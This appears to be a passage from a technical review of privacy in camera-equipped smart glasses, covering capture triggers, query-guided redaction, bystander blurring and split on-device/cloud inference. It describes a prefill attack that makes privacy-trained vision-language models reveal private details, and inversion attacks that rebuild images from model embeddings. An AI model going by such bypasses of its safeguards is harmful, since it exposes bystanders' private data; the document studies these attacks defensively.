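A camera can stay off until the user asks for a picture. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable* (Tussa, Heredia and Roy, 2025) describes a device that hooks over the ear. When the wearer says "hey dotty" and asks about something in view, it takes a single photo and sends it to the wearer's phone. To reduce false activations, the researchers trained the wake-phrase detector on near-rhymes such as "hey dobby".

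The microphone used the most power, and listening for the phrase would empty the small battery in about two hours. Tussa and colleagues therefore designed the device for short sessions that the wearer starts, such as a half-hour walk. This also protects people's privacy, because the device does not listen between sessions.

Ren and Lu (2025), in *Gaze Archive*, replaced the spoken phrase with a double tap on a ring. The glasses then take one picture and record where the wearer is looking. Software draws a rectangle around that point, covering about 17 degrees of the wearer's view, and enlarges it if it cuts through an object that seems relevant. In a test of 2,936 questions about images, storing a sharp copy of only this region gave about the same accuracy as storing the whole sharp image and took less than a third of the space. However, the method limits only what the system keeps. The glasses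 still photograph the full scene, and the model processes all of it before the system discards the rest.

Capturing a picture with a tap took 2.38 seconds on average, compared with 7.57 seconds with a phone, and the 16 participants found it much less effort. Ren and Lu count it as an advantage that other people hardly notice the tap. This is a serious drawback for bystanders, because seeing someone raise a phone is often their only warning. A trigger can sharply reduce the number of pictures taken, but it can also make bystanders less likely to notice when one is taken.

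### Automatic triggers

Deliberate triggers do not work for finding lost objects, a popular use of smart glasses. People who lose their keys did not notice where they put them down, so they would not have tapped a ring to record that moment. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that could start the camera automatically, and most have chosen signs that the wearer is handling an object.

*EgoTrigger* (Paruchuri, Hersek and colleagues, 2025) uses sound to trigger a wearable camera. The software analyses audio in four-second windows, each starting two seconds after the last, and estimates the probability that the wearer is handling something, such as a drawer or a medicine bottle. If the probability passes a threshold, the camera runs for one second.

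Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EventHOI*, used an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness at each pixel. Walking and head movements change the brightness almost everywhere, so a motion sensor helps to filter them out. If it detects that the wearer is walking, the colour camera stays off. For head turns, the software corrects the movement $f$ that it sees at each point in the picture:

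$$f_{\text{res}} = f - (f^{\top}u)\,u$$

Here $u$ is the direction in which the head's rotation should have shifted that point, and $f_{\text{res}}$ is the movement left after subtracting the part in that direction. If the remaining movement fills a patch of at least 5% of the view, the software treats it as the wearer's hands and starts taking one colour picture a second.

*THOR* (Shahi, Shahabi and colleagues, 2025) uses a 32-by-24-pixel thermal sensor, pointed down at the wearer's body, to control how often a colour camera takes pictures. The software compares each thermal image with recent ones. When the wearer's pose changes markedly, which suggests a new activity, the camera takes pictures more often for a while. The system crops these pictures to the hand and the object in it.

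*Real Eyes Realize Faster* (2026) uses an eye tracker to help choose which frames of a continuous stream to keep. A steady gaze indicates a clear picture, and a change in the pupil indicates that something has caught the wearer's interest.

| System | Always-on sensor | Pictures saved | Result on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paruchuri and colleagues | Microphone | 54% fewer frames than full video | 75.7% of questions answered correctly, against 77.3% |
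| Zhang, Cui and colleagues | Event camera and motion sensor | 0.42 frames a second instead of 1 | Accuracy 1.2% lower |
| Shahi and colleagues | Thermal sensor | 97% less colour video | F1 score, which counts both missed and wrong answers, of 95% against 94% |
| *Real Eyes Realize Faster* | Eye tracker and colour camera | Keeps 10% of frames | Same classification performance |

The savings are real, but they can't be used to rank the systems, because the systems have different starting points and tasks. EventHOI starts from one picture a second, already far below the rate of normal video. THOR identifies which of about 30 kinds of activity is happening, which is easier than answering a question such as "Where did I leave my medication?" THOR's one-point gain is also weak evidence that less data improves accuracy, because the researchers trained its model specially for cropped pictures.

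Paruchuri and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they also tested a timer that took one frame every five seconds. With the timer, the system used 79% fewer frames than with full video and answered 71.9% of questions correctly. Out of 340 questions, it got about five fewer right with the sound trigger than with full video, and about 18 fewer with the timer. The trigger used more than twice as many frames as the timer to recover those 13 answers. Whether that gain justifies the extra frames depends on how much loss of quality one tolerates, which Ganesh and colleagues call $\alpha$. On a second test with 1,071 questions, the timer did relatively worse, with 34.6% correct against 40.1% for the trigger and 41.1% for full video.

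On five ordinary videos, EgoTrigger falsely activated the camera 2.4 times a minute, equivalent to 144 times an hour, while the worst rate in the smart speaker study was below one an hour. Paruchuri and colleagues consider 2.4 a minute practical because the camera still stays off most of the time. This is a fair argument about battery life, but each false activation records whoever is in front of the wearer.

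EventHOI also made mistakes in its 20-hour trial with ten people. Moving pictures on a television caused it to record 3.8% more five-second windows than it should have, and moving pictures on phones added another 1.2%. Bystanders and pets added only 0.3%. The bystander figure is encouraging, but the phone errors are a privacy concern because most people especially don't want a camera to photograph their phone screens.

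All these systems select pictures for usefulness, mainly to save power and storage. The pictures they keep show hands holding things, which can include letters, tablets and bank cards. An automatic trigger therefore probably protects the privacy of a stranger across the street more than that of the wearer or of someone who hands the wearer a document.

The always-on sensor collects data too. EgoTrigger records about half as much video but keeps a microphone on at all times, which is a poor trade-off in a quiet office where the conversation is more sensitive than the view. The eye tracker in *Real Eyes Realize Faster* needs intimate data about the wearer because it uses the pupil as a sign of arousal. A thermal sensor that detects a warm hand against a cooler background is a much better choice to leave always on.

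### Fewer frames, a narrower view and simpler sensors

A designer can reduce what each recording contains even if no trigger controls when the sensor records. Frame rate is the easiest setting to change. Zhang, Cui and colleagues found that three vision-language models recognised what people were doing with their hands about as well from one frame a second as from two. Accuracy fell sharply below one frame a second. A company that streams 15 frames a second for this task would struggle to show that it needs that many.

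Narrowing a camera's view can keep people out of the recording entirely. Shahi and colleagues describe an earlier head-worn camera for studying eating that pointed downwards, so it recorded the wearer's hands and torso but left out most bystanders. They also describe HabitSense, which masks the background, removing nearly half of the video while still recognising the target gestures with an F1 score above 90%. But they point out that the background can be necessary, because without the sink or the kitchen counter in view, a system may confuse brushing teeth with drinking water. A designer who removes too much risks failing the adequacy test in Article 5(1)(c).

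Lower resolution has the same limit, because some tasks need a detailed picture. Brilliant Labs, a small maker of smart glasses, told Gizmodo (*Can Smart Glasses Ever Be Privacy-Friendly?*) that the camera on its planned Halo glasses captures only enough detail for an AI model to interpret the picture, which the system then discards. The glasses had been delayed several times and were still unreleased when the article appeared. A low-resolution camera may well be able to tell a medicine box from a mug, but reading the expiry date takes much more detail, and a camera that can read small print can usually also record a face across the table.

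For a device with one fixed job, an ordinary camera may be unnecessary. In *Minimalist Vision with Freeform Pixels* (2024), Jeremy Klotz and Shree Nayar of Columbia University replaced the usual grid of millions of square pixels with a handful of light detectors, each behind a mask whose shape a neural network had learned for the task. Eight such pixels were enough to monitor a room or estimate traffic flow, and they captured too little detail to show what anyone looked like. The drawback is that the masks are physical, so the camera cannot be reprogrammed for a new task. The thermal and event-camera systems of 2025 and 2026 compromise by running a simple sensor all the time and using a full colour camera when the task requires it.

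Data from simpler sensors may still identify people. Event cameras record changes in brightness, but engineers also use them to reconstruct video, as Zhang, Cui and colleagues mention, so a manufacturer cannot assume that the recordings protect people's privacy. Depth sensors measure the distance to each surface. A robot vacuum cleaner that steers by these measurements can find the table without photographing the letter on it, although it still produces a floor plan of someone's home.

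### Glasses without a camera

Some companies leave the camera out. Even Realities' Even G2 glasses show messages, directions and other text in the lenses but have no camera or speakers. The company's chief executive, Will Wang, told Gizmodo that including a camera would be "irresponsible" until rules and data handling are in order and people trust them. Wang competes with Meta and has an interest in saying so, but his company has also given up the features that sell most smart glasses. In their survey of smart glasses, Zhang and colleagues count light, camera-free display glasses as one of four product types that have emerged since 2025, and give the Halliday G2 as another example.

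Glasses without a camera cannot photograph a stranger, even after a software update, which is a stronger guarantee than any privacy setting. But they also cannot read a letter to a blind person, and if they have a microphone, the points about wake phrases still apply. As a compromise, Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggested to Gizmodo a physical shutter over the lens. The wearer controls the shutter and other people can see whether it is closed, but it protects nobody if the wearer forgets to close it.

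### The case for continuous sensing

Many engineers think the most valuable assistant would act without waiting for a request. *Full System Architecture Modeling for Wearable Egocentric Contextual AI* (2025) argues that an assistant must observe the world around its user to build up personal context. It also expects all of this context data to move eventually from the device to a service that stores it and answers questions about it. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), another survey, distinguishes smart glasses from earlier wearables by their continuous observation of both wearer and surroundings. In *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), Gao, Sui and colleagues list unrequested help as a research direction, though they want it to remain under human control.

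This argument is somewhat persuasive, because a warning about a pan left on the stove is useless if the cook has to ask for it. A strict limit of one picture per request would prevent such warnings and most memory features.

Continuous recording may not be the best way to build a memory, even for the user. Ren and Lu argue that it fills the archive with irrelevant pictures and makes the useful ones harder to find. In their tests, search results got worse as the archive grew to 1,000 pictures, unless the system also stored the time, the location and a description of the background. With that information, the right picture was among the top three results 96.4% of the time. A larger archive therefore tends to require more data about each picture.

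The clearest examples of continuous sensing on sale are devices that record sound, such as Amazon's Bee devices. Phone assistants with a live camera can follow a scene, but only while the user keeps the session open and holds up the phone. Heat and battery life still limit continuous sensing on glasses. Ray-Ban Meta glasses limit each video to three minutes, partly because they overheat, according to Zhang, Cui and colleagues. Shahi and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's glasses lasted about four hours with moderate photo use but only about 30 minutes with the AI assistant active. Always-on visual assistants remain mostly a research subject, as in *VisionClaw* (2026), a study of AI agents on smart glasses that acknowledges the privacy concerns.

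Small batteries have therefore limited how much data devices collect, and efficient triggers could remove that limit. Zhang, Cui and colleagues estimate that a small wearable camera taking one picture a second would run for about 1.1 hours on a typical battery and take roughly 4,000 pictures. At EventHOI's average of 0.42 pictures a second, a device that lasted through a 14-hour day would take about 21,000, five times as many despite recording less each hour. A company that reports only the percentage of frames it saves would miss this increase.

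A narrower trigger could keep some of the benefit. A wearer who wants to know whether she took her tablets could authorise a detector for that one action and leave the camera off for everything else. Shahi and colleagues describe an earlier device of this kind for studying diet, in which a motion sensor detects the hand moving to the mouth and triggers a single photo. They object that such detectors often don't work for other activities and still produce false alarms. The false alarms are a problem, but the limit to one activity helps data minimisation. A detector for eating cannot also record phone calls, so a wearer who wants help with both would have to switch on two detectors.

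## Removing faces, documents and background before an image is sent

A good trigger reduces the number of pictures, but each remaining picture still shows whatever was in front of the lens. To protect people, software on the glasses or the paired phone can redact each picture before uploading it, by blacking out, blurring or cutting out parts. The hard part is choosing what to remove, because a letter on the table may be exactly what the wearer is asking about, or it may be something the company should never receive.

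A company could instead upload the whole picture and train its model not to repeat private details. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Output Suppression*, using pictures that combined real faces with invented names, addresses and phone numbers. After training, most of the models did not reveal the details. But when the researchers supplied the first few words of the answer that the untrained model would have given, almost every training method failed, and the models revealed details they could still read. Even if the training worked, the company would already have received the whole picture.

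### Blurring everything on a list

The simplest redaction removes a fixed set of sensitive things, such as faces, number plates and documents, from every picture. The software does not need to interpret the wearer's question, bystanders get the same protection whatever the wearer asks, and an inspector can check the result by looking at it.

Zaree and colleagues measured how removing a fixed list of items affects a model's answers. Their filter removed every sensitive item that its detectors found, including text and screens. On a set of everyday scenes, it left no face that recognition software could match to the original. But GPT-6.1 Sol, a cloud model from OpenAI, answered only 30.4% of questions about the filtered scenes correctly, compared with 86.7% for the unedited pictures. If a blind user asked such a system to read a letter, the filter would black out the letter before the model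 received the picture, so the data would not be adequate for the purpose under Article 5(1)(c).

The filter reduced accuracy even when the questions weren't about anything private. In a second set of photos, where the questions covered matters such as the identity, colour and number of objects, correct answers fell from 82.6% to 41.7%. The list probably covers too much of an ordinary scene, since shop signs, printed mugs and tablets all count as text or screens.

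A more flexible list of what to remove helps only a little. *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to accept a definition of private information in ordinary words, such as "names only", and to mark the matching text in a picture. It was very accurate, with F1 scores nearly always above 0.9. However, the researchers had printed the fake names and phone numbers over the pictures in clean computer fonts, which are easier to read than a creased letter in a dim kitchen. A definition that includes names would also hide the sender's name from a user who asks who wrote a letter.

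Removing a fixed list of items also leaves a lot of information behind, especially clues to location. In *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhari, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blurred or covered sensitive objects in 736 photos of 11 landmarks, then asked a model eight questions about each, such as where it was taken. The answers contained less personal information overall, but those about location stayed relatively close to the originals because the buildings and the layout of the scene remained visible. The researchers count this as preserved usefulness, although it is a leak for anyone who wants to hide where they are. The test exaggerates the problem by using famous landmarks, which are easy to recognise, but understates it by using LLaVA-1.5, which is much weaker than current models. Zaree and colleagues gave pictures from their fixed filter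 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which still placed 23.0% of them within 25 km of the right spot, down from 58.3% without protection.

People can also be recognised without their faces. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) lists clothing, body shape, posture and gait as features that software can use to identify someone, so its system covers the whole person with a plain grey rectangle. With people covered this way, software that identifies them by their outline was right 10.86% of the time, no better than the 11.12% expected from guessing.

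To make a video look better, MIRAGE can replace each grey rectangle with an artificial person drawn by a cloud service, but keeping the rectangle is better for privacy. The service needs data on how the real person moved. MIRAGE alters the movements first, but software retrained on the altered movements still identified 26.2% of people, compared with 90.25% from the original movements. The researchers say this removes 72.5% of the attacker's advantage over guessing, which implies that guessing would succeed about 2% of the time. An attacker who obtained the altered data would therefore do more than ten times better than chance.

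### Using the question to decide what to remove

In November 2026 Zaree and colleagues published Query-Guided Visual Minimization (QGVM), which uses the question to decide what to remove. It runs on equipment that the user trusts. The cloud model receives only the edited picture, the question and a short note explaining that the black areas are deliberate. Each pixel in the edited picture $I'$ is either unchanged or black:

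$$I'(x) = V(x; I, q)\, I(x)$$

Here $I$ is the original picture, $q$ is the question, $x$ is the position of a pixel, and $V$ is a mask with the value 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to black out. The software calculates the mask in four stages:

1. It locates what the question refers to. An object detector uses the question as its search text and draws boxes around up to ten matching things. The software discards any box that covers more than half the picture.
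2. It lists the sensitive items. Without using the question, other detectors search the picture for faces, number plates, text, screens, documents, tattoos, medical labels, and signs or house numbers that show a location.
3. It decides which of these items the answer requires.
4. It draws the mask.

The third stage involves three decisions. The first is about types of information. For each of the eight types, the software asks a small language model whether an assistant must see that type to answer the question. The language model reads the question but never sees the picture. Its scores for the answers "Yes" and "No", written $y_t$ and $n_t$ for type $t$, give

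$$p_t = \frac{e^{y_t}}{e^{y_t} + e^{n_t}}$$

A type counts as necessary if $p_t$ is above 0.2. For text the threshold is 0.03, because a system that wrongly hides text cannot answer a request to read it. Zaree and colleagues chose these values by testing, and they warn that $p_t$ is a score, not a true probability.

The second decision is about individual items, since a question about one person's face does not require everyone else's. An item $i$ qualifies if at least half of its area lies inside one of the boxes from the first stage:

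$$\frac{\text{area of } B_i \text{ inside } G}{\text{area of } B_i} \ge \frac{1}{2} \quad \text{for at least one } G$$

$B_i$ is the box around the item, and $G$ stands for any of the boxes from the first stage.

The third decision is which text to keep. If the score for text is above 0.2, the software keeps all the text in the selected region, because the user has probably asked to have something read. If the score is between 0.03 and 0.2, the language model scores each piece of text separately. The software then keeps the pieces that score above 0.2, or the highest-scoring piece if none of them does.

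To draw the mask for a question about a particular object, the software first blacks out everything beyond the boxes and a small margin around them. It then goes through the sensitive items from largest to smallest, covering the unnecessary ones and restoring the necessary ones. Because it handles small items last, it can leave one line of text visible on an otherwise hidden document, or hide a face within a visible region.

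Suppose a man is wearing a jacket with a name badge, and the user asks what colour the jacket is. The first stage should draw a box around the man or his jacket, and the second should find his face and the badge. Neither is needed to answer the question, so the cloud model receives a picture of a jacket with a black patch where the badge was. If the user asks what is written on the badge, the software restores the text because the answer depends on it. The man's face stays black, because QGVM never reveals a face merely on the grounds that the person is relevant to the question.

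In several doubtful cases, QGVM discloses more of the image so that the user gets an answer. If the detector finds nothing that matches the question, the background stays visible, along with every item of a necessary type. Certain words, such as "room" and "street", also turn off background removal, so a question about the breed of a dog in the street would probably leave the whole street visible in the uploaded image. QGVM also does not check whether the request is acceptable, which is the first test under contextual integrity. It uploads the question unedited, so "What does this letter from the clinic say?" would reveal that there is a letter from a clinic even if the image were entirely black.

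### What QGVM hides and what it costs

Zaree and colleagues tested QGVM mainly on two sets of pictures. They used DoxBench, which has 256 questions about 149 photos, to test whether an attacker could work out where a photo was taken. They used Scene-Privacy, which has 186 questions about 65 pictures, to test for leakage of faces and text not needed to answer the question.

The researchers then tried to recover private information from the edited pictures. They used face recognition software to try to match each unnecessary face to the original, at a threshold that would match only 0.1% of strangers. They also used a vision-language model to try to transcribe private text, and counted a text as recovered if the model got at least half of it. GPT-6.1 Sol answered the questions and, in a separate test, guessed the locations.

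| Treatment of the picture | Correct answers, DoxBench | Correct answers, Scene-Privacy | Faces matched | Private text recovered | Located within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 86.7% | 98.9% | 80.2% | 25.7% |
| Fixed filter | 41.7% | 30.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Cropping to QGVM's boxes | 83.5% | 86.1% | 57.4% | 45.8% | 9.8% |
| Prompt-Guided Prefiltering | 77.5% | 86.3% | 27.7% | 29.0% | 10.5% |
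| General model told to redact | 68.4% | 82.7% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 9.6% |
| QGVM | 85.3% | 86.5% | 4.5% | 23.3% | 5.8% |

Prompt-Guided Prefiltering, an earlier method, keeps the parts of a picture that relate to the question. It was designed to compress images, so it unsurprisingly protects privacy less well. In the fifth row, the researchers simply told Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that can run locally, to choose what to keep and what to hide.

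Cropping is the most informative comparison because it uses the same boxes as QGVM. Cropping alone left more than half of the unnecessary faces recognisable because they were inside the part of the picture that the question was about, like the face above the jacket. The drop to 4.5% therefore comes from listing sensitive items and deciding whether each is necessary. For a Scene-Privacy question about the surname on the shirt of a player in the middle of a celebration, QGVM was the only one of the eight treatments Zaree and colleagues compared that led to the right answer without exposing a face or other private text.

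QGVM reduces answer quality only slightly on these two sets. Sol did slightly better on DoxBench with the edited pictures than with the originals, though this may be chance. Claude Opus 5.5's share of correct answers fell from 82.2% to 79.0% on DoxBench and from 91.1% to 86.5% on Scene-Privacy. But without the note about the black areas, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of correct answers on DoxBench fell much further, from 67.9% to 54.9%.

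Text is less well protected, and an attacker could still recover nearly a quarter of the private text that the questions did not require. Protection against location attacks also depends on the attacker. Sol placed 35.3% of the original pictures within 25 km of where they were taken, but only 15.4% of the QGVM versions. For Opus, the figure fell from 58.3% to 34.2%, and plain cropping worked about as well as QGVM. Most of QGVM's protection against location attacks seems to come from removing the background. In a development test on street photos, location software placed 30.0% of QGVM's pictures within 750 km, and leaving the background in raised this by 15.5 percentage points.

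### Most mistakes reveal too much

These averages do not show whether QGVM changes its decision when the question changes. Zaree and colleagues therefore wrote 99 pairs of questions, covering 34 pictures. The questions in each pair were about the same item in the same picture, but only one required the item. A treatment passed only if the item was visible for that question and hidden for the other.

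QGVM passed on 69.6% of the pairs, Prompt-Guided Prefiltering on 51.3%, the general model on 47.7% and cropping on 29.1%. The fixed filter scored zero, as expected, because it treats every question alike. QGVM's lead over cropping is statistically significant, but its lead over Prompt-Guided Prefiltering narrowly misses significance after correction for the number of comparisons.

QGVM errs mostly by revealing too much. It kept the item visible for 97.1% of the questions that required it, but hid it for only 71.8% of those that did not. It failed on 30.4% of the pairs, and about 93% of those failures involved revealing something unnecessary. If that pattern holds for name badges, QGVM would leave the wearer's name visible for more than a quarter of questions about the colour of a jacket.

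Failing to hide a badge is worse than leaving a user without an answer, because the user notices the missing answer and can ask again, while nobody notices the exposed badge. Wake-phrase thresholds have the same problem.

When the researchers traced 30 leaks of unnecessary private text, 28 had happened because the system wrongly treated the text as necessary, so better detectors would not prevent most of these leaks. The language model that decides which text is necessary has only 1.5 billion parameters and has no access to the picture. A larger model might do better, but it would have to run on the user's own equipment, and QGVM already takes about 1.1 seconds per picture on a server graphics processor.

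Zaree and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, which would set a mathematical limit on what any attacker could learn from the picture. They report how often particular attackers succeeded, and a better attacker may succeed more often, as the gap between Sol and Opus shows. Chaudhari, Chen, Umair and their respective colleagues also rely on such tests. The usefulness figures are somewhat uncertain too, because a single small model graded all the answers and nobody checked its grades by hand.

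### Documents in blind users' photos

Letters, bank cards and prescription labels are harder to remove, especially when the photographer cannot see what is in the frame. Researchers have studied this problem with datasets built from photos taken by blind and partially sighted people, including the early VizWiz-Priv and the more recent BIV-Priv-Seg, which outlines each private object.

Zaree and colleagues set aside 651 pictures from BIV-Priv-Seg for a final test. The test had 586 questions meant to be answerable without the private text and 485 that asked for text to be read. One picture showed a prescription label, and the question was about the surface. QGVM blacked out only the label and the answer stayed the same, whereas cropping the picture left the name on the label readable.

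Across all the questions that did not need private text, an attacker recovered 15.3% of that text from QGVM's pictures, compared with 33.9% for Prompt-Guided Prefiltering and 74.9% for cropping. But the model's answers to QGVM's pictures matched its answers to the originals only 56.7% of the time, compared with 62.7% for Prompt-Guided Prefiltering and 82.4% for cropping.

When the user wanted something read, the answer matched in 56.8% of cases with QGVM, 70.0% with Prompt-Guided Prefiltering, 81.5% with cropping and 4.1% with the fixed filter. A blind person who asks QGVM to read a letter would often get a different answer, or none. Of the reading failures that the researchers examined, 68% occurred because the system misjudged what was necessary, mostly by keeping too little text or failing to detect that the question required reading.

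These percentages are rough. They measure agreement with a small model's first answer, which may be wrong. A model also wrote the questions, and no person checked whether answering them required the private text.

The researchers also tried changing parts of QGVM on separate development pictures. The results show how closely the two kinds of error are linked:

| Version of QGVM | Reading questions with the same answer | Unnecessary text recovered |
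|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 56.0% | 13.5% |
| Keeps all text in the regions it needs | 67.9% | 22.2% |
| Always checks each piece of text separately | 38.1% | 8.7% |
| Uses keywords instead of a language model | 52.4% | 7.9% |
| Does not restore small items on hidden ones | 33.4% | 11.9% |

The keyword version leaks much less here and loses only 3.6 points on reading, but its share of correct answers on Scene-Privacy was 7.1 points lower. A simpler version that made one decision per item, without the three separate steps, also did worse. It preserved only 32.9% of reading answers in the final test and left 21.5% of unnecessary faces recognisable on Scene-Privacy.

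A designer could reasonably choose the second row for blind users. A sighted user can see a black rectangle in a preview and restore the text under it. A blind user who hears that the text is not visible cannot tell whether the letter was out of the frame or the software hid it. The assistant should at least say that it has hidden some text and offer to send it. Even perfect redaction does not protect the letter that the user wants read, because the cloud model needs its contents to answer.

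### Who decides which faces to blur

QGVM hides bystanders when the question does not require them, but they cannot choose whether they are hidden. *BystandAR* (Corbett, David-John and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed specifically to protect bystanders on the HoloLens 2, a mixed reality headset. It covers their faces before other apps on the headset can access them.

BystandAR uses the wearer's gaze and voice to work out who is a bystander. It leaves the person the wearer looks at and talks to uncovered, and covers everyone else. In support of this approach, Corbett and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people look at their conversation partner more than 60% of the time, and that eye contact with a stranger becomes unwelcome after about 3.3 seconds. In a study with 16 participants, BystandAR covered 98.14% of bystanders' faces and correctly identified the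 conversation partner in 96.27% of frames. Gao and colleagues point out that a fast-moving face can stay exposed for a moment, because the software saves computing power by not searching every frame for faces.

The results are good, but the wearer's behaviour still decides who gets protection. *BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) gives the example of a wearer who asks a stranger for directions. The wearer looks at the stranger, so the software uncovers the stranger's face, though the stranger has agreed only to give directions. Someone who stares at a woman on a train might uncover her face in the same way. Gaze is decent evidence of whom the wearer is interested in, but it isn't evidence that the person agrees to be seen by the system.

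Al Aaraj and Markopoulou want bystanders to decide for themselves whether their faces are blurred. In their first system, BystandARIA, a bystander carries a small LED that flashes a code, and the glasses blur faces when they detect it. The system detected the signal 85% of the time on average, and 80% of the time at its maximum range of four metres. According to Gao and colleagues, matching each signal to the sender's face was still only a proposal.

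BLINDSPOT, their later system, does match signals to faces. It runs on a phone and can use any of three signals. These are the results for one person standing still in normal indoor light:

| Signal | What the bystander needs | Maximum range | Correct responses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiping a hand across the face | Nothing | 3 m | 90–100% | 0.15–0.2 seconds |
| Flashing LED | A small light | 10 m | 85–100% | About 0.6 seconds |
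| Radio signal | An ultra-wideband tag | 10 m | 85–100% | About 2 seconds |

To stop people from signalling on someone else's behalf, the software also estimates the distance to the face from its size in the picture and, separately, the distance to the hand, light or tag. It ignores the signal if the two distances differ by more than 10%.

Each signal has a weakness. In bright light, the system recognised the LED at ten metres only 65% of the time. With six people moving around, it misread ordinary hand movements as signals in 9.17% of trials. The radio tag is the most discreet option, and participants in a small preliminary study preferred it. But the phone processes 30 frames a second, so a two-second delay leaves the face uncovered in about 60 frames.

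The larger problem is that bystanders must notice the camera and carry the right device or know the right gesture, and the camera must run compatible software. There is no common standard for these signals. BLINDSPOT also leaves a face visible until the person objects, which is the opposite of privacy by default.

### Recognising people in order to leave them out

It would be much easier for bystanders to object once and have every pair of glasses respect that objection. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou describe an earlier system, Cardea, that works roughly this way. People register their preferences along with their faces, and the camera software uses facial recognition to apply those preferences.

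To find the one person on a bus who has objected, the software has to analyse every passenger's face and compare it with the register, including those of people who have never heard of it. Someone also has to keep a central database of the faces of people who particularly want to avoid cameras. Honouring a single objection can therefore require more sensitive data about everyone than an ordinary photo would.

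Signals avoid facial recognition, but they may identify people in another way. BLINDSPOT remembers the Bluetooth address of a person's tag for as long as the matching face stays in view. If a tag always used the same address, other devices could use it to track the owner, so a practical version would need to change addresses regularly.

Blurring every face by default is the cleaner solution, because the software only has to detect faces, not identify them. SITARA, another system that Gao and colleagues describe, blurs all faces on the glasses and keeps an encrypted copy of the originals. A trusted outside service can release a face later if the person shown consents. In tests on a small Raspberry Pi computer, the basic protection used 1.68 times as much energy as recording alone, and the full system used 2.8 times as much. The extra energy use is a serious problem for glasses that already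 have trouble with battery life.

MIRAGE extends this approach to the whole body, but it stores data that can be used to recognise people again. So that people can later consent to having their image restored, the glasses calculate a face template, a list of numbers that can identify a person, for everyone they track. They then encrypt the template and store it with pictures of the person. Someone who merely walks past may therefore leave behind a biometric record, even if nobody ever wants to restore their image. Encryption keeps this record from the wearer and the cloud company only as long as the outside service that controls the keys is honest and secure, which Umair and colleagues assume.

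Default blurring also protects only the people the software detects. MIRAGE's detector found 97.6% of people in its main test, so a few people in a busy street would still appear uncovered. A company could delete the originals instead of encrypting them, which would remove the need for templates, keys or an outside service. But it could then never restore people who would have liked to appear, such as the grandfather in the background of the birthday video.

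## Processing on the device or in the cloud

After the software redacts a picture, a vision-language model has to read what is left, and the manufacturer decides where that happens. The whole model can run on the glasses or the paired phone. Alternatively, the device can run the first part of the model and send a server the numbers it calculates from the picture, or it can send the picture to a sealed server designed so that not even the operator's staff can see the data inside. This choice determines what leaves the user's control, but it does not change what the camera records. In the kitchen example, the camera captures the husband and his laptop under all three designs.

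### Running the whole model locally

If everything runs locally, no company receives the picture, so it can't be stolen from a company's server, and users don't have to verify a company's promises about how it handles the picture. The ear-worn device from Tussa and colleagues does this by running compressed models on the wearer's phone.

Commercial assistants often process some tasks on the device and others in the cloud. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) studied Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's phones and computers. On macOS 15.4, proofreading, rewriting, image generation and photo clean-up ran on the computer, while summarising a text or drafting an email reply used Apple's servers. Few users would guess this division, and the researchers found that the software chooses where to process a task without telling the user and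 has no setting that restricts it to local models. Apple has since released new models, so the division may have changed.

Memory is one reason processing is divided between the device and the cloud. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 3.5 gigabytes if compressed to four bits. A recent phone can run the compressed version, but light glasses have little room for it. Local models can also process less input at once. According to SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*, Apple's on-device model can handle about 4,000 tokens (units of input, such as parts of words) at once, compared with 32,000 for its most capable server model. Some models turn a single photo into 576 tokens. At that rate, seven photos would fill the on-device model's limit, leaving no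 room for the user's question.

Battery life is a tighter limit for glasses. Meta's glasses lasted only about half an hour with the AI assistant active, even though the main model runs on a server. The glasses that the Dutch data protection authority tested also used external servers. Moving the model to the phone reduces the load on the glasses but drains the phone's battery.

Small models also make more mistakes. In the tests by Zaree and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can run locally, answered about 68% of the DoxBench questions correctly, while the two cloud models answered about 82% correctly. Newer small models are probably better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which dates from 2025, but cloud models have improved too. The gap may not matter for a question about a jacket, but it could matter a great deal to a blind person who wants to know the dose on a medicine box.

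Local processing does not guarantee that a picture stays private. If the phone saves the photo, anyone who can unlock the phone can look at it, and if the phone also backs it up automatically, a company receives a copy.

### How a picture becomes tokens

Engineers can reduce the load on the device by splitting the model, so that the phone runs the first part and a server runs the rest. The server then receives numbers instead of a picture. Luo, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks*, describe the usual path from pixels to tokens. With the figures for LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that researchers often use, it looks like this:

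1. The software resizes the picture to 336 by 336 pixels.
2. It cuts the picture into square patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total.
3. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns each patch into a list of 1,024 numbers. It compares the patches with one another, so each list also contains some information about the rest of the picture.
4. A smaller network, the projector, converts the lists into image tokens, which the language model processes together with the words of the question.

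Sending the encoder's output instead of the picture does not in itself guarantee that faces are left out, even though a person cannot read the numbers. The encoder produces 589,824 numbers (576 × 1,024), more than the 338,688 in the resized colour picture.

### Rebuilding the picture from the numbers

An attacker can learn to reverse the process. They run many pictures of their own through the same model, record the numbers that come out, and train a second network to turn the numbers back into pictures. Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, write the training goal as

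$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta}(h_i),\, x_i\big)$$

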